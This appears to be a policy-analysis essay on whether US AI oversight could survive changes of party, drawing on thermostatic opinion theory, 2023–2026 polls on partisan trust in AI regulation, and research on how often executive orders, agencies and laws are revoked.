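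People who judge policy by the president's party will sometimes get its direction wrong. If a Republican president tightened AI oversight, many voters might still assume he was loosening it, and their demand for regulation would keep rising. Under a Democratic president, demand might start to fall before any new rule took effect. Coggins and colleagues note that earlier research found thermostatic responses even when governments were not acting.

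### Policies that build their own support

A separate line of research suggests nearly the opposite. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in the 1990s that established policies tend to create their own support, which makes them hard to abolish. A program's beneficiaries organize to defend it, and other people come to see it as a normal part of government. Researchers call this self-reinforcing feedback.

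Republicans once opposed Social Security, the public pension program, but stopped after it passed and became very popular. Some even said that they would protect it better than Democrats would, as Coggins and colleagues recount. With the Affordable Care Act, public support fell while Congress debated the bill. When Republicans later tried to repeal the law, support for repeal started high and also fell during the debate, according to Matt Grossmann, who interviewed Soroka and Wlezien for the Niskanen Center. The public may have resisted repeal because it would move policy too far the other way, as the thermostatic theory predicts, or because people had come to value the law, as the theory of self-reinforcing attachments predicts.

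The theories conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different lengths of time. Thermostatic responses appear over a few years, while attachment to a program can take decades to form. The theories also concern different questions, since a public that has stopped asking for new rules may still object to losing the ones it has. Suppose again that the public's ideal level of regulation is 60 and the actual level is 55. Demand for more is weak, at +5, but a repeal that cut regulation to 20 would raise demand to +40.

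This weakens the simplest version of the argument about AI, in which people get tired of regulation and welcome its repeal. Falling demand for more regulation means only that the gap between what people want and what they have is closing. A thermostatic public will ask for less regulation only if policy has gone past the level it prefers, or if people wrongly believe it has.

AI oversight also seems less likely than Social Security to build strong support, because its benefits are much harder to see than a pension payment. The groups with the clearest stake in keeping AI rules might be the auditors that companies must hire under those rules, and perhaps companies that have already paid to comply and want their competitors to do the same. They could lobby effectively, but they are few compared with pensioners.

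### Whether the thermostat itself causes swings

A thermostat normally keeps a room's temperature steady. A public that acts like one wants less regulation when policy tightens and more when it loosens. Whether this could destabilize regulation depends on how strongly the government reacts to public demand, as an example with made-up numbers shows.

Put regulation on a scale from 0 to 100. The public always wants 50, and policy starts at 20. In each round the government looks at the gap between policy and 50, and moves policy by a share g of that gap:

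new policy = old policy + g × (50 − old policy)

| Share of the gap (g) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 35 | 42.5 | 46.25 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 65 | 42.5 | 53.75 |
| 2.2 | 20 | 86 | 6.8 | Off the scale |

With g = 0.5, the government closes half of the gap each time, and policy settles toward 50 without passing it. With g = 1.5, the government overreacts to the gap of 30 by adding 45, which takes policy to 65, and it then has to cut back. Each swing is half the size of the one before, so policy still settles. With g = 2.2, each swing is 1.2 times as large as the last, and policy never settles. In general, the gap in each round is (1 − g) times the previous one, so the swings grow only if g is above 2.

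American spending seems to have been well below that point. Multiplying Soroka and Wlezien's estimates of the two responses gives the share of the gap that the government closed in a year, which is about 10% for defense, 8% for health and 30% for welfare. These shares are rough and probably too low, because the public's response to spending builds up over more than one year. But they would have to be several times larger for policy to overshoot even once.

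Delay makes overshooting easier. Suppose g is 0.5, but the government acts on the gap from the round before, and policy has been at 20 for two rounds. Policy then rises to 35, then to 50, and then overshoots to 57.5 because the government is still responding to a gap that has already closed. Congress can take years to turn public demand into a law, so overshooting is a realistic risk for AI legislation.

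Regulation is also harder to adjust in small steps than spending is. Congress can raise a budget by 3%, but a company either needs a license to release a model or doesn't. If the public wants something in between, both options will leave many people dissatisfied. Agencies can reduce this problem by changing which companies a rule covers or how strictly they enforce it.

A different process can produce the same swings in demand. Suppose the public still wants 50, but two parties alternate in power, and the first always sets policy at 20 and the second at 80. Demand for regulation will be +30 under the first and −30 under the second. Pollsters will see a strong thermostatic response, although nobody has changed their mind and the government isn't responding to opinion.

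We might not be able to tell from the policy record alone which process was at work. In the earlier illustration, a g of exactly 2 would also make policy jump between 20 and 80 forever. However, the low estimates of g for American spending make strong reactions to opinion an unlikely cause of large swings. Wlezien reached a similar conclusion in 1995 from the long movements in opinion, which drifted toward conservatism through the 1970s and toward liberalism through the 1980s. He argued that opinion would have settled quickly if politicians had responded only to public demand.

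Opinion could still matter through elections. Wlezien told the Niskanen Center that Democrats in office tend to move policy to the left of the average voter, and further left the longer they stay. He thinks this may help explain why Americans often want a change after two terms. But his argument is about policy as a whole, and few people are likely to choose a president because of AI rules. Voters unhappy about prices or immigration could replace the government and get a rollback of AI oversight they never asked for.

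### How trust and demand combine

If AI regulation becomes a partisan issue, with Democrats wanting more of it than Republicans, trust in the regulator and demand for regulation should combine roughly like this:

| President | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Trust the regulator more, and more of them think there is enough regulation | Trust the regulator less and want less regulation |
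| Republican | Trust the regulator less but want more regulation | Trust the regulator more, and fewer of them think there is too much regulation |

Democrats who distrust a regulator because they expect it to be too weak have little reason to want it abolished. Republicans under a Democratic president have two reasons to support a rollback, since they distrust the regulator and want little regulation.

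Coggins and colleagues use a simple model to give a reason to expect this. They place people on a line from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative), with Democratic policy at 30 and Republican policy at 70. A third of people are to the left of both parties, a third between them and a third to the right of both. Under a Democratic president, only the left third wants the government to do more. Under a Republican president, the middle third does too, so the share rises from 33% to 67%. The left and right thirds give the same answer under either president.

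Many of the strongest partisans are probably near those ends. Their trust in the regulator would shift when the presidency changed parties, while their demand for regulation stayed the same. For example, the most committed Republican opponents of regulation would want less of it under every president but distrust the regulator only under a Democrat.

Support for oversight could therefore be weakest under Democratic presidents, just when the government is most willing to expand it. Republicans would have two reasons to oppose it, and people in the middle would be more likely to think the government was doing enough. Democrats would trust the regulator but might feel less need to campaign for oversight with their party in charge. Under a Republican president, Democrats would want more oversight, and Republicans might tolerate a regulator run by their own party. A testing center might face less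 public hostility under a Republican president than under the Democratic president who created it.

This is an inference from separate studies of trust and demand, and it could be wrong. It assumes the parties take clear and opposite positions on AI. Distrust may also limit what people want a regulator to do. A Democrat who wants stricter AI rules might still oppose giving Trump's commerce secretary the power to suspend a model, and prefer detailed laws that courts can enforce. She would tell a pollster she wants more regulation but might not support the bill in front of Congress.

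Demand for regulation fits the timing of rollbacks better than out-party distrust, which fades just as the party gains power. Demand should be near its lowest after four or eight years of a Democratic president, just as a Republican takes over, and near its highest when a Democrat replaces a Republican. If opinion helps cause rollbacks, it probably does so more through demand than through trust. But going by the figures for business regulation, demand would shift by only a few points. That might make a rollback slightly easier for a president who already wanted one, but it seems unlikely to persuade a president who didn't.

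## What polls show about trust in AI regulators and demand for AI rules

Republicans now trust the government to regulate AI more than Democrats do, a reversal since Biden left office. Trust in the government as a whole has shifted in the same way. Yet most Democrats and most Republicans want more AI regulation, despite their very different opinions of the government that would write it.

### How trust changed sides

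In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI fell by nine points between 2024 and February 2026, while the share of Democrats who doubt it rose by 20. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) groups independents who lean toward a party with that party.

In Fox News polls of about 1,000 registered voters each, Democrats and Republicans almost exactly swapped levels of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. In April 2023, 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans had at least some confidence that the government could "properly regulate" AI. By June 2025, under Trump, the figures were 30% and 52%. Confidence among all voters hardly moved, from 39% in 2023 to 38% in 2025 and 36% in January 2026 (Fox News, 2026). Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were one of the few groups in which most people were confident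 (57%).

The pollsters interviewed everyone by phone in 2023 but let some people answer online in 2025. This change could have shifted the results a little, but it's unlikely to have moved the two parties' results in opposite directions.

Democrats' doubts seem to be about who would regulate AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) describes a Pew survey of 3,605 adults from March 2025, two months after Trump took office. Among Democrats, 36% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and about a third trusted the European Union. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China.

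However, Democrats may simply prefer the EU's stricter approach. A single survey can't show whether they also trusted the EU more than the US under Biden.

### How the swing compares with trust in government

A simple measure of the swing is the change in the gap between the parties. In the 2023 Fox News poll, Democrats were 19 points more confident than Republicans. In 2025 they were 22 points less confident, a change of 41 points. In Pew's figures, the change was 29 points.

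Both are far smaller than the 161-point shift in the gap on Gallup's question about the executive branch, but similar to the 40-point shift on the Partnership for Public Service's question about the federal government, which doesn't mention the president. People seem to answer questions about AI regulation much as they answer questions about the federal government in general.

The size of the partisan gap at a given time supports the same conclusion. In January 2026, 44% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats trusted the federal government at least a majority of the time, according to Napolitan News Service (2026). That 28-point gap is a little wider than the 22-point gap on AI in the June 2025 Fox News poll.

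Unlike in Gallup's results, even the president's own supporters have little confidence in the government on AI. Most Democrats doubted it in 2024, and most Republicans did in 2026. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of adults expected government policy to fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately, and that Republicans were divided. So even in the party that creates an AI regulator, perhaps only half of people would have much confidence in it. This could make the regulator easier to close, because few voters would feel they were losing something they relied on.

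### Whether people are judging the regulator or the president

These questions all ask about "the government" rather than CAISI or any other specific office, so they test the premise about AI regulators only indirectly. Many people may be answering with Trump in mind.

Most Democrats have probably extended their opinion of Trump to AI, whereas many Republicans have yet to form a view. *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from September 2026, found that 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's performance as president and 4% approved of his AI policy. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure about it.

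The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done better or worse than him on eight issues. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, as Annenberg's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) points out, but the gap on prescription drug costs was only a point wider. It is still a very large gap for an issue on which neither party has a settled program. The 22% of each party who said Harris would have done about the same are a better sign that some people are open to persuasion.

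Voters are much less sure which party would handle AI better. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% preferred the Republicans and 40% the Democrats. Fox News (2026) found in April that 51% preferred the Democrats and 46% the Republicans.

These polls may overstate how many people have a preference. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 39% of adults said neither party could be trusted on AI. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

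### Demand for more regulation

Annenberg also has the best recent question on demand, because it asks people to compare what the government has done with what they want. Between February 17 and March 20, 2026, it asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said too little. Another 9% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans said too much, while 39% of Republicans said about the right amount.

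On Wlezien's measure of net support (the share saying there is "too little" regulation minus the share saying "too much"), demand for more AI regulation was 68 points among Democrats and 46 among Republicans. Few people in either party want less regulation.

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found a smaller difference between the parties in October 2026, with 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanting more regulation. Among all adults, 66% did, up six points since December 2025 (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

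In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. These results show concern about AI but don't directly measure demand for rules.

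The parties are closer still on questions that make people choose between safety and innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll that asked 1,002 registered voters which of the two regulation should put first.

| What people said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026) | 77% | 53% |
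| They want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research, October 2026) | 74% | 61% |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow, September 2026) | 76% | 54% |
| Protecting the public should come before innovation (Balara, May 2026) | 83% | 77% |
| Safety is their top priority on AI (*Trump and AI*, September 2026) | 80% | 73% |

At least half of Democrats seem to distrust the government on AI and also want it to do more. Pew and Annenberg both interviewed people in February 2026. If the two samples are comparable, 74% of Democrats lacked confidence and 77% said "too little", so at least 51% must hold both views. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to want the federal government rather than the states to lead on AI regulation (57% against 48%), even though they had less confidence in it.

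Republicans held the same two views in April 2023, under a Democratic president. In a Fox News poll that month, 71% of them thought it was important for the federal government to regulate AI, while two-thirds had little or no confidence that it could. This counts against the expectation that Republicans under a Democratic president would distrust the regulator and want less regulation. But there were almost no federal AI rules to object to in 2023. A better test would be Republican opinion under a Democratic president who had put strict rules in place.

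### How firm the support is

People can tell a pollster they want more regulation without giving anything up, so questions that mention a drawback are more informative. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9% were opposed.

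Support that high has to include many Republicans. Even if Republicans made up only 30% of the adults polled, and all of the 14% who didn't support the requirement were Republicans, slightly more than half of Republicans would still have supported it.

But most people would see slower AI development as a benefit of the standards. When Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47% said they should slow down. A question about losing access to a useful AI product, or paying more for one, would be a harder test of support for the standards.

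Support for a new agency has also been much more partisan than support for regulation in general. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 70% of Democrats but 36% of Republicans favored a federal agency to regulate AI. Republicans may object to new agencies whatever their purpose, or they may have been reluctant to create one under Biden. When Navigator asked people to name the three groups they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, and 33% chose a new federal agency.

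A politician could therefore support AI safety in general but close the office responsible for it, and lose fewer votes than polls on regulation would suggest.

### Signs that the parties are moving apart

Opinions of AI companies have become more partisan since 2024. Pew found that the share of people with little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The Axios Harris poll, which scores the reputations of well-known companies, shows a similar change. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*. The partisan gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X.

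Control of a company doesn't change with the presidency, so these shifts must have another source. People may be judging AI companies partly by how close they seem to be to Trump. Anthropic's case fits this explanation. It angered the Trump administration in 2026 by refusing to remove safeguards against using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its scores among Republicans and Democrats differ by only one point. If people do judge companies this way, they might judge CAISI the same way. But Anthropic is only one company, and it may differ from OpenAI in other ways that matter to the public.

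By 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about AI, because concern had risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans. The share of Democrats who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, who had been the more concerned party, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. If both trends continued, Democrats would soon be clearly more worried than Republicans.

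The parties may already have diverged on the pace of AI. In a poll that ended on June 1, 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The gap was five points, compared with 22 in AP-NORC's poll four months later. Between the two polls, Trump publicly rejected calls to slow AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage, so some Republicans may have followed him. But the polls used different samples and slightly different questions, which could account for much of the change.

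Competition with China and other international questions also divide the parties. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 80% of voters favored developing AI carefully, while 20% preferred to move fast and stay ahead of countries such as China. Most Republicans favored careful development, but they were more likely than Democrats to favor speed (Balara, 2025). By May 2026, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. AP-NORC found that Republicans were more likely to give high priority to competing with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm.

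These disagreements could eventually extend to domestic safety rules. A Republican who supports testing may turn against it if party leaders say it helps China. For now, most Republicans seem to want the United States to be careful with AI and also lead in it.

### Which kind of issue AI is

In the implied thermostat, people infer the direction of policy from the president's party. It should work only on partisan issues, not on nonpartisan or cultural shift ones. AI has some features of all three kinds of issue.

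Demand for AI rules looks mostly nonpartisan. Majorities in both parties want more rules, and voters are almost evenly divided over which party would do better on AI. According to Rothschild, Trump wants to build AI as fast as possible, other Republicans are more cautious, and Democrats have no common position. Voters would struggle to guess a politician's AI policy from party alone.

People can still guess Trump's position, however. In *Trump and AI*, 55% of likely voters thought he put innovation first and 13% thought he put safety first. Even among Republicans, 42% said innovation and 28% said safety. If many people believe that the president is loosening oversight or refusing to tighten it, demand for AI rules could rise, as the implied thermostat predicts, even before the parties settle on opposite positions. But if people have learned this from Trump's statements rather than from his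 party, they may not expect the same of another Republican.

The main evidence for treating AI as a cultural shift issue is the long rise in concern about it. The share of adults who are more concerned than excited rose under presidents of both parties, from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, and Pew Research Center (2026) put it at 52% in June 2026. But part of the rise in support for equal rights came from younger generations, and the evidence on AI and age is inconsistent, because younger people seem more pessimistic about AI but no keener to regulate it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 thought regulation was urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over.

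AI is closest to a nonpartisan issue on whether to regulate it, and looks more partisan on whom to trust to do so. This may change as more voters care about AI, because politicians will have more reason to take positions that set them apart. Navigator found that the share of people who put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026.

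### Separating politics from the advance of AI

AI improved rapidly over the same years in which the presidency changed hands, so a change in opinion could reflect either. The two explanations do make different predictions. More powerful AI should move Democrats and Republicans in roughly the same direction, whereas a new president should move them in opposite directions. We can use this to split each change into a part that the parties share (c) and a part that pulls them apart (p):

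change among Republicans = c + p

change among Democrats = c − p

So c is the average of the two changes, and p is half the difference between them. In Pew's figures on confidence in the government, for example, doubt changed by −9 among Republicans and +20 among Democrats, so c is +5.5 and p is 14.5, ignoring the sign.

| Measure | Republicans | Democrats | Shared change | Opposite change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
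| Confident that the government can regulate AI (Fox News, 2023–2025) | +21 | −20 | +0.5 | 20.5 |
| Little or no confidence in the government on AI (Pew, 2024–2026) | −9 | +20 | +5.5 | 14.5 |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies (Pew, 2024–2026) | −7 | +6 | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, 2023–2025) | −9 | +5 | −2 | 7 |

The opposite change is larger on all four measures, so advances in AI can't easily explain the changes in trust. The method assumes that developments in AI affect both parties equally, which may be wrong. In the Axios Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages. If Democrats feel more threatened by AI, better models could reduce their confidence more than Republicans', whoever is president. That might explain some of the increase in Democrats' doubts, but it hardly explains why Republicans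 became more confident.

We can't do the same calculation for demand, because the recent questions about wanting more regulation have no matching results from Biden's presidency. The six-point increase in Navigator's polls happened entirely under Trump, so either AI's progress or a thermostatic reaction to a Republican president could explain it. But the increase looks too fast to be mainly thermostatic, given how slowly opinion on business regulation has moved away from the president's party. News about AI is a likelier cause, especially since the share of Navigator's respondents who called AI a priority rose from 11% to 21% between August and October 2026.

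A survey experiment would test the influence of party more directly. Researchers would describe the same AI rule to three randomly assigned groups, telling one that Trump supported it, another that leading Democrats did, and the third nothing about its supporters. Any differences between the groups' answers would come from the endorsement. None of the polls discussed here did this. Annenberg's question about Harris comes closest, but it is a comparison of two politicians and doesn't describe a rule.

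If such an experiment found large effects, the agreement between the parties could end once party leaders took clear positions. Small effects would suggest that people's views on AI rules don't depend on who proposes them.

### What polls under a Democratic president would show

The White House has changed parties only once since pollsters began asking regularly about AI regulation. The earliest it could change again is January 2029, and repeating the same polls then would help answer two questions that the present data can't.

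An open question is whether trust would reverse again under a Democratic president. If people mainly trust a government run by their own party, Republicans' doubts about the government on AI should rise again and Democrats' should fall, even before the new president does anything about AI. If Democrats are instead reacting to what Trump's government has done, their confidence should recover only after they see policy change.

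The other is how demand responds. Under Trump, the thermostat and the advance of AI push demand the same way. Under a Democratic president they would push in opposite directions, as long as AI kept advancing. Repeating Annenberg's question would then separate several possibilities:

| Change in the share who say "too little" | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Falls in both parties before any new rules | People are inferring policy from the president's party |
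| Falls in both parties only after new rules | People are responding to the rules |
| Falls sharply among Republicans only | AI is becoming a partisan issue, and Republicans are turning against regulation |
| Stays level or rises in both parties | Demand doesn't depend on the president, or worry about AI outweighs any response |

A serious AI accident in the same period would make all of these harder to interpret. Pollsters could make the comparison more useful by starting to ask about CAISI by name while a Republican is still president. Otherwise they will have no earlier figure to compare with later ones, and we still won't know whether voters distinguish CAISI, which tests AI models, from the president it works for.

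## How often executive orders, agencies and laws are undone

Only officials can roll back AI oversight, whatever voters think of it. AI policy is too new to show how often they will, so the best evidence comes from other fields, where researchers have counted the orders, agencies and laws that American governments have undone. Institutions are more likely to be undone after a change of party, though for most of them the increase has been modest. Very few of the studies measure public trust.

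### The hazard rate

Most of these studies estimate a hazard rate, which is the chance that a policy still in force ends during the next period. Suppose the government opens 100 offices in the same year. If 10 close in the first year, the hazard rate for that year is 10%. If 18 of the remaining 90 close in the second year, that year's rate is 20%. An office's chance of surviving both years is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

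Researchers follow each order, agency or law year by year, noting whether it ended and who was in power. An agency that is still open when the study stops counts toward the years at risk but not toward the closures. To measure the effect of politics, researchers often use a model in which each circumstance multiplies the risk:

hazard = baseline hazard × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

For example, x₁ could be 1 in years when the president comes from a different party than the president in office when the agency began, and 0 in other years. If b₁ is 0.52, an opposing president multiplies the agency's risk by e^0.52, or about 1.7.

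### Executive orders

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) applied this method to the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She expected presidents to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagreed with. She also expected orders to be less durable if they were signed while one party held both the White House and Congress, because they needed less compromise. Her results supported the theory.

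Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected errors in her data and extended it to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. The average order had an 11% chance of being revoked during the next presidential term, and the chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. Most revocations came from a president of the same party as the one who signed the order.

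The estimates also depend on which other factors the analysis includes. When Lowande and Poznansky varied these factors in a rerun of Thrower's analysis, most of the effects changed size or even direction. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most consistent. Many revocations also remove outdated orders rather than reverse current policy. A single order that Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for about 23% of the revocations in the original data, and the White House described everything it revoked as obsolete or inactive.

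But the long-run average probably understates the risk to an important order signed today. New presidents have recently revoked far more of their predecessors' orders, according to figures from *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on the limits of presidential power, and Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*.

| New president | Predecessor's orders revoked | Period |
|---|---|---|
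| George W. Bush | 25 | First year (2001) |
| Barack Obama | 9 | First year (2009) |
| Donald Trump | 11 | First year (2017) |
| Joe Biden | 42 | First 100 days (2021) |
| Donald Trump | 91 | January and February 2025 |

Biden signed 162 executive orders, according to Pew Research Center. Trump revoked 56% of them, including the 2023 order on AI, in about six weeks. Biden had revoked about 19% of the 220 orders from Trump's first term.

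On a few subjects, policy has switched nearly every time the presidency changed parties. Reagan barred foreign aid to organizations abroad that provide abortions. Clinton lifted the ban, Bush restored it, Obama lifted it, Trump restored and widened it, and Biden lifted it again. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes a similar sequence, starting in 1992, over whether federal contractors must tell employees that they don't have to join a union. The parties clearly disagree on both issues, and a president can change either policy without building or dismantling anything.

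Orders with physical or otherwise permanent results are harder to reverse. A new president can stop building a border wall but still inherits the miles already built, and can't make a declassified document secret again. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents had revoked 21% of orders with such lasting results, compared with 30% of other orders. Most AI orders seem to belong to the second group, since they set up reviews and reporting duties that someone has to keep carrying out.

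### Agencies and programs

Lewis (2002) found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that 251 of the 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, or 59%, had closed by the end of that period, despite agencies' reputation for permanence. On average, just under 4% of existing agencies closed each year.

An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found only 27 closures among 421 agencies. Lewis points out that it covered only agencies that existed in 1923 or in 1973, so it missed every agency that opened and closed between those years.

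Lewis estimates that an opposing president raised an agency's yearly risk of termination by about 67%. The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, since an agency's defenders are more likely to control one of them under divided government. The risk was highest when one party had created the agency while in full control and the other party later gained full control. Lewis puts that increase at 236%, but his figure includes the effect of unified rather than divided government. His coefficients imply that the risk was about 2.8 times as high under full control by the opposing party as under full control by the agency's own party.

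An agency's legal basis mattered about as much as the president's party. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. With both effects combined, an agency without a statute faced roughly three times as much risk of ending under an opposing president as a statutory agency did under a friendly one. CAISI began under Biden without a statute of its own, so both factors raise its risk.

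We can't apply Lewis's percentages directly to CAISI, because his data leave out research institutions and offices too small to appear in the government's official manual. His definition of an ending also differs from the loss of durability that matters for AI oversight. He counted an agency as ended if its name, location and function all changed, even if much of its staff and work continued elsewhere. For instance, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but gave its remaining work to a new transportation board. But an agency that kept its name and lost its staff and purpose would count as a survivor.

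In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked the domestic programs that the federal government set up between 1971 and 2003, distinguishing those that ended from those that Congress restructured. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that a program had a 4–5% chance of one or the other in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programs would end or change substantially within a decade. Congress was more likely to end, restructure or cut a program when the balance between the parties had shifted a lot since the program was created.

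In a given year, the average agency is more likely to end than the average executive order is to be revoked, even though a president can revoke an order with a signature. *Between Two Fires* puts the yearly chance of revocation at 1.1%, using 2,951 orders from 1955 to 2013. The rate is probably this low because most orders stop mattering long before anyone would bother to revoke them. So even if AI oversight rests on instruments that are easy to undo, that isn't enough to predict a rollback, because somebody in power also has to want one.

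### Laws

Congress repeals major laws much less often. Birkhead and Ragusa (2015) identified 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012 in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, or about two every three years. Repeal was most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had just returned from a long period in the minority (Ragusa, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, LegBranch, 2015).

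The two conditions reinforce each other. Republicans regained both houses in 1995 after many years without them, and in the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity would have raised the probability of repeal by 208%. For a party that had controlled both houses throughout the previous decade, more unity made no difference in the model. The cycle predicted for AI is somewhat different, because if the parties alternate every few years, neither is out of power for long, and the pressure to repeal may have less time to build.

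An earlier study by Ragusa of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 counted the loss of even one major provision as a repeal, according to Good Authority. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), he reported that the risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed and then declined.

The broader definition of repeal matters because a law can stay in force while losing much of its content. By 2017, Republicans had held more than fifty symbolic votes against the Affordable Care Act. They then controlled the White House and both houses of Congress but still failed to repeal most of it, according to the publisher's description of *Congress in Reverse*, Ragusa and Birkhead's later book. They did remove the penalty for not buying insurance. Scheffler (2024) shows that Congress and the courts have repealed or cut back several of the law's other important provisions,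 some before they took effect and some with little public attention. An AI law could likewise lose its requirements for audits or incident reporting while remaining in force.

### Agency rules and the Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send their final rules to Congress, which then has about 60 working days to cancel them by passing a resolution of disapproval with simple majorities. If the session ends before the 60 days are up, the next session gets a fresh period to act.

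The president can veto a resolution under the Congressional Review Act, and few presidents want to cancel their own agencies' rules. The act therefore matters mainly in the months after the White House changes parties, if the new president's party also controls both houses of Congress.

Before 2017, Congress had used the Congressional Review Act to cancel only one rule, a 2001 rule on workplace injuries. It then canceled 15 rules in 2017, three in 2021 and at least 16 in 2025. The 2025 total includes three waivers that had let California set stricter vehicle emission standards, although the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that the waivers weren't rules under the act.

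Democrats probably used the act less in 2021 partly because they had only half the seats in the Senate. The act also suits a party that wants less regulation, because Congress can use it to delete a rule but not to rewrite one. The Democrats' three targets included a Trump rule that had loosened methane limits, and canceling it restored the stricter limits.

Once Congress has canceled a rule, the agency can't issue another in "substantially the same" form unless a new law allows it, so a cycle of undoing and restoring rules could stop after a cancellation. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for AI developers in September 2024. Even if Biden's officials had finished it before leaving office, the new Congress could have canceled it, because in early 2025 Congress could cancel rules issued since about August 2024. It would then have been difficult for a later president to restore.

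### How risk adds up over several terms

Differences in the risk of being undone compound as the presidency changes hands. Suppose an executive order has a 10% chance of revocation during a friendly president's term and a 60% chance during a hostile one's. Its chance of surviving two terms of each kind is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 13%. A statute with risks of 2% and 10% would have a 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 78%, chance of surviving the same four terms.

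The 60% figure is invented, but it's close to the share of Biden's orders that Trump revoked in early 2025. Lowande and Poznansky's results suggest roughly 9% and 13.5% for the average past order.

| Instrument | Risk in a friendly term | Risk in a hostile term | Chance of surviving two of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order (invented) | 10% | 60% | 0.13 |
| Statute (invented) | 2% | 10% | 0.78 |
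| Average past order (approximate) | 9% | 13.5% | 0.62 |

Nearly all of the risk to the first order comes from hostile terms. Eliminating the risk in friendly terms would raise the order's chance of survival only from 0.13 to 0.16, whereas halving the risk in hostile terms would raise it to 0.40. Supporters of AI oversight would therefore gain most from measures that make oversight at least tolerable to the other party.

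The calculation assumes that every order of a given type faces the same risk, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that 60% of orders are so divisive that the first hostile president is certain to revoke them, while the other 40% are uncontroversial and face only a 10% risk in each friendly term and none in hostile terms. The first hostile president would revoke the same share of orders as before, but about 32% of orders would survive all four terms. An institution that has survived one hostile administration is therefore probably one of the safer ones.

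### Why some reforms last

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines why some reforms last after the coalition that passed them has broken up. He argues that the groups that lost can keep lobbying after a law passes to get their advantages back. In his account, reforms last when they dismantle the institutions through which those groups used to get their way, and when companies and others make investments that depend on the new rules.

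Congress deregulated US airlines in 1978 and abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes. Airlines then rebuilt their businesses around competition. The tax reform of 1986 changed institutions and business practices less. Congress closed many loopholes in return for lower rates, but left itself free to create new ones, which it did over the following years.

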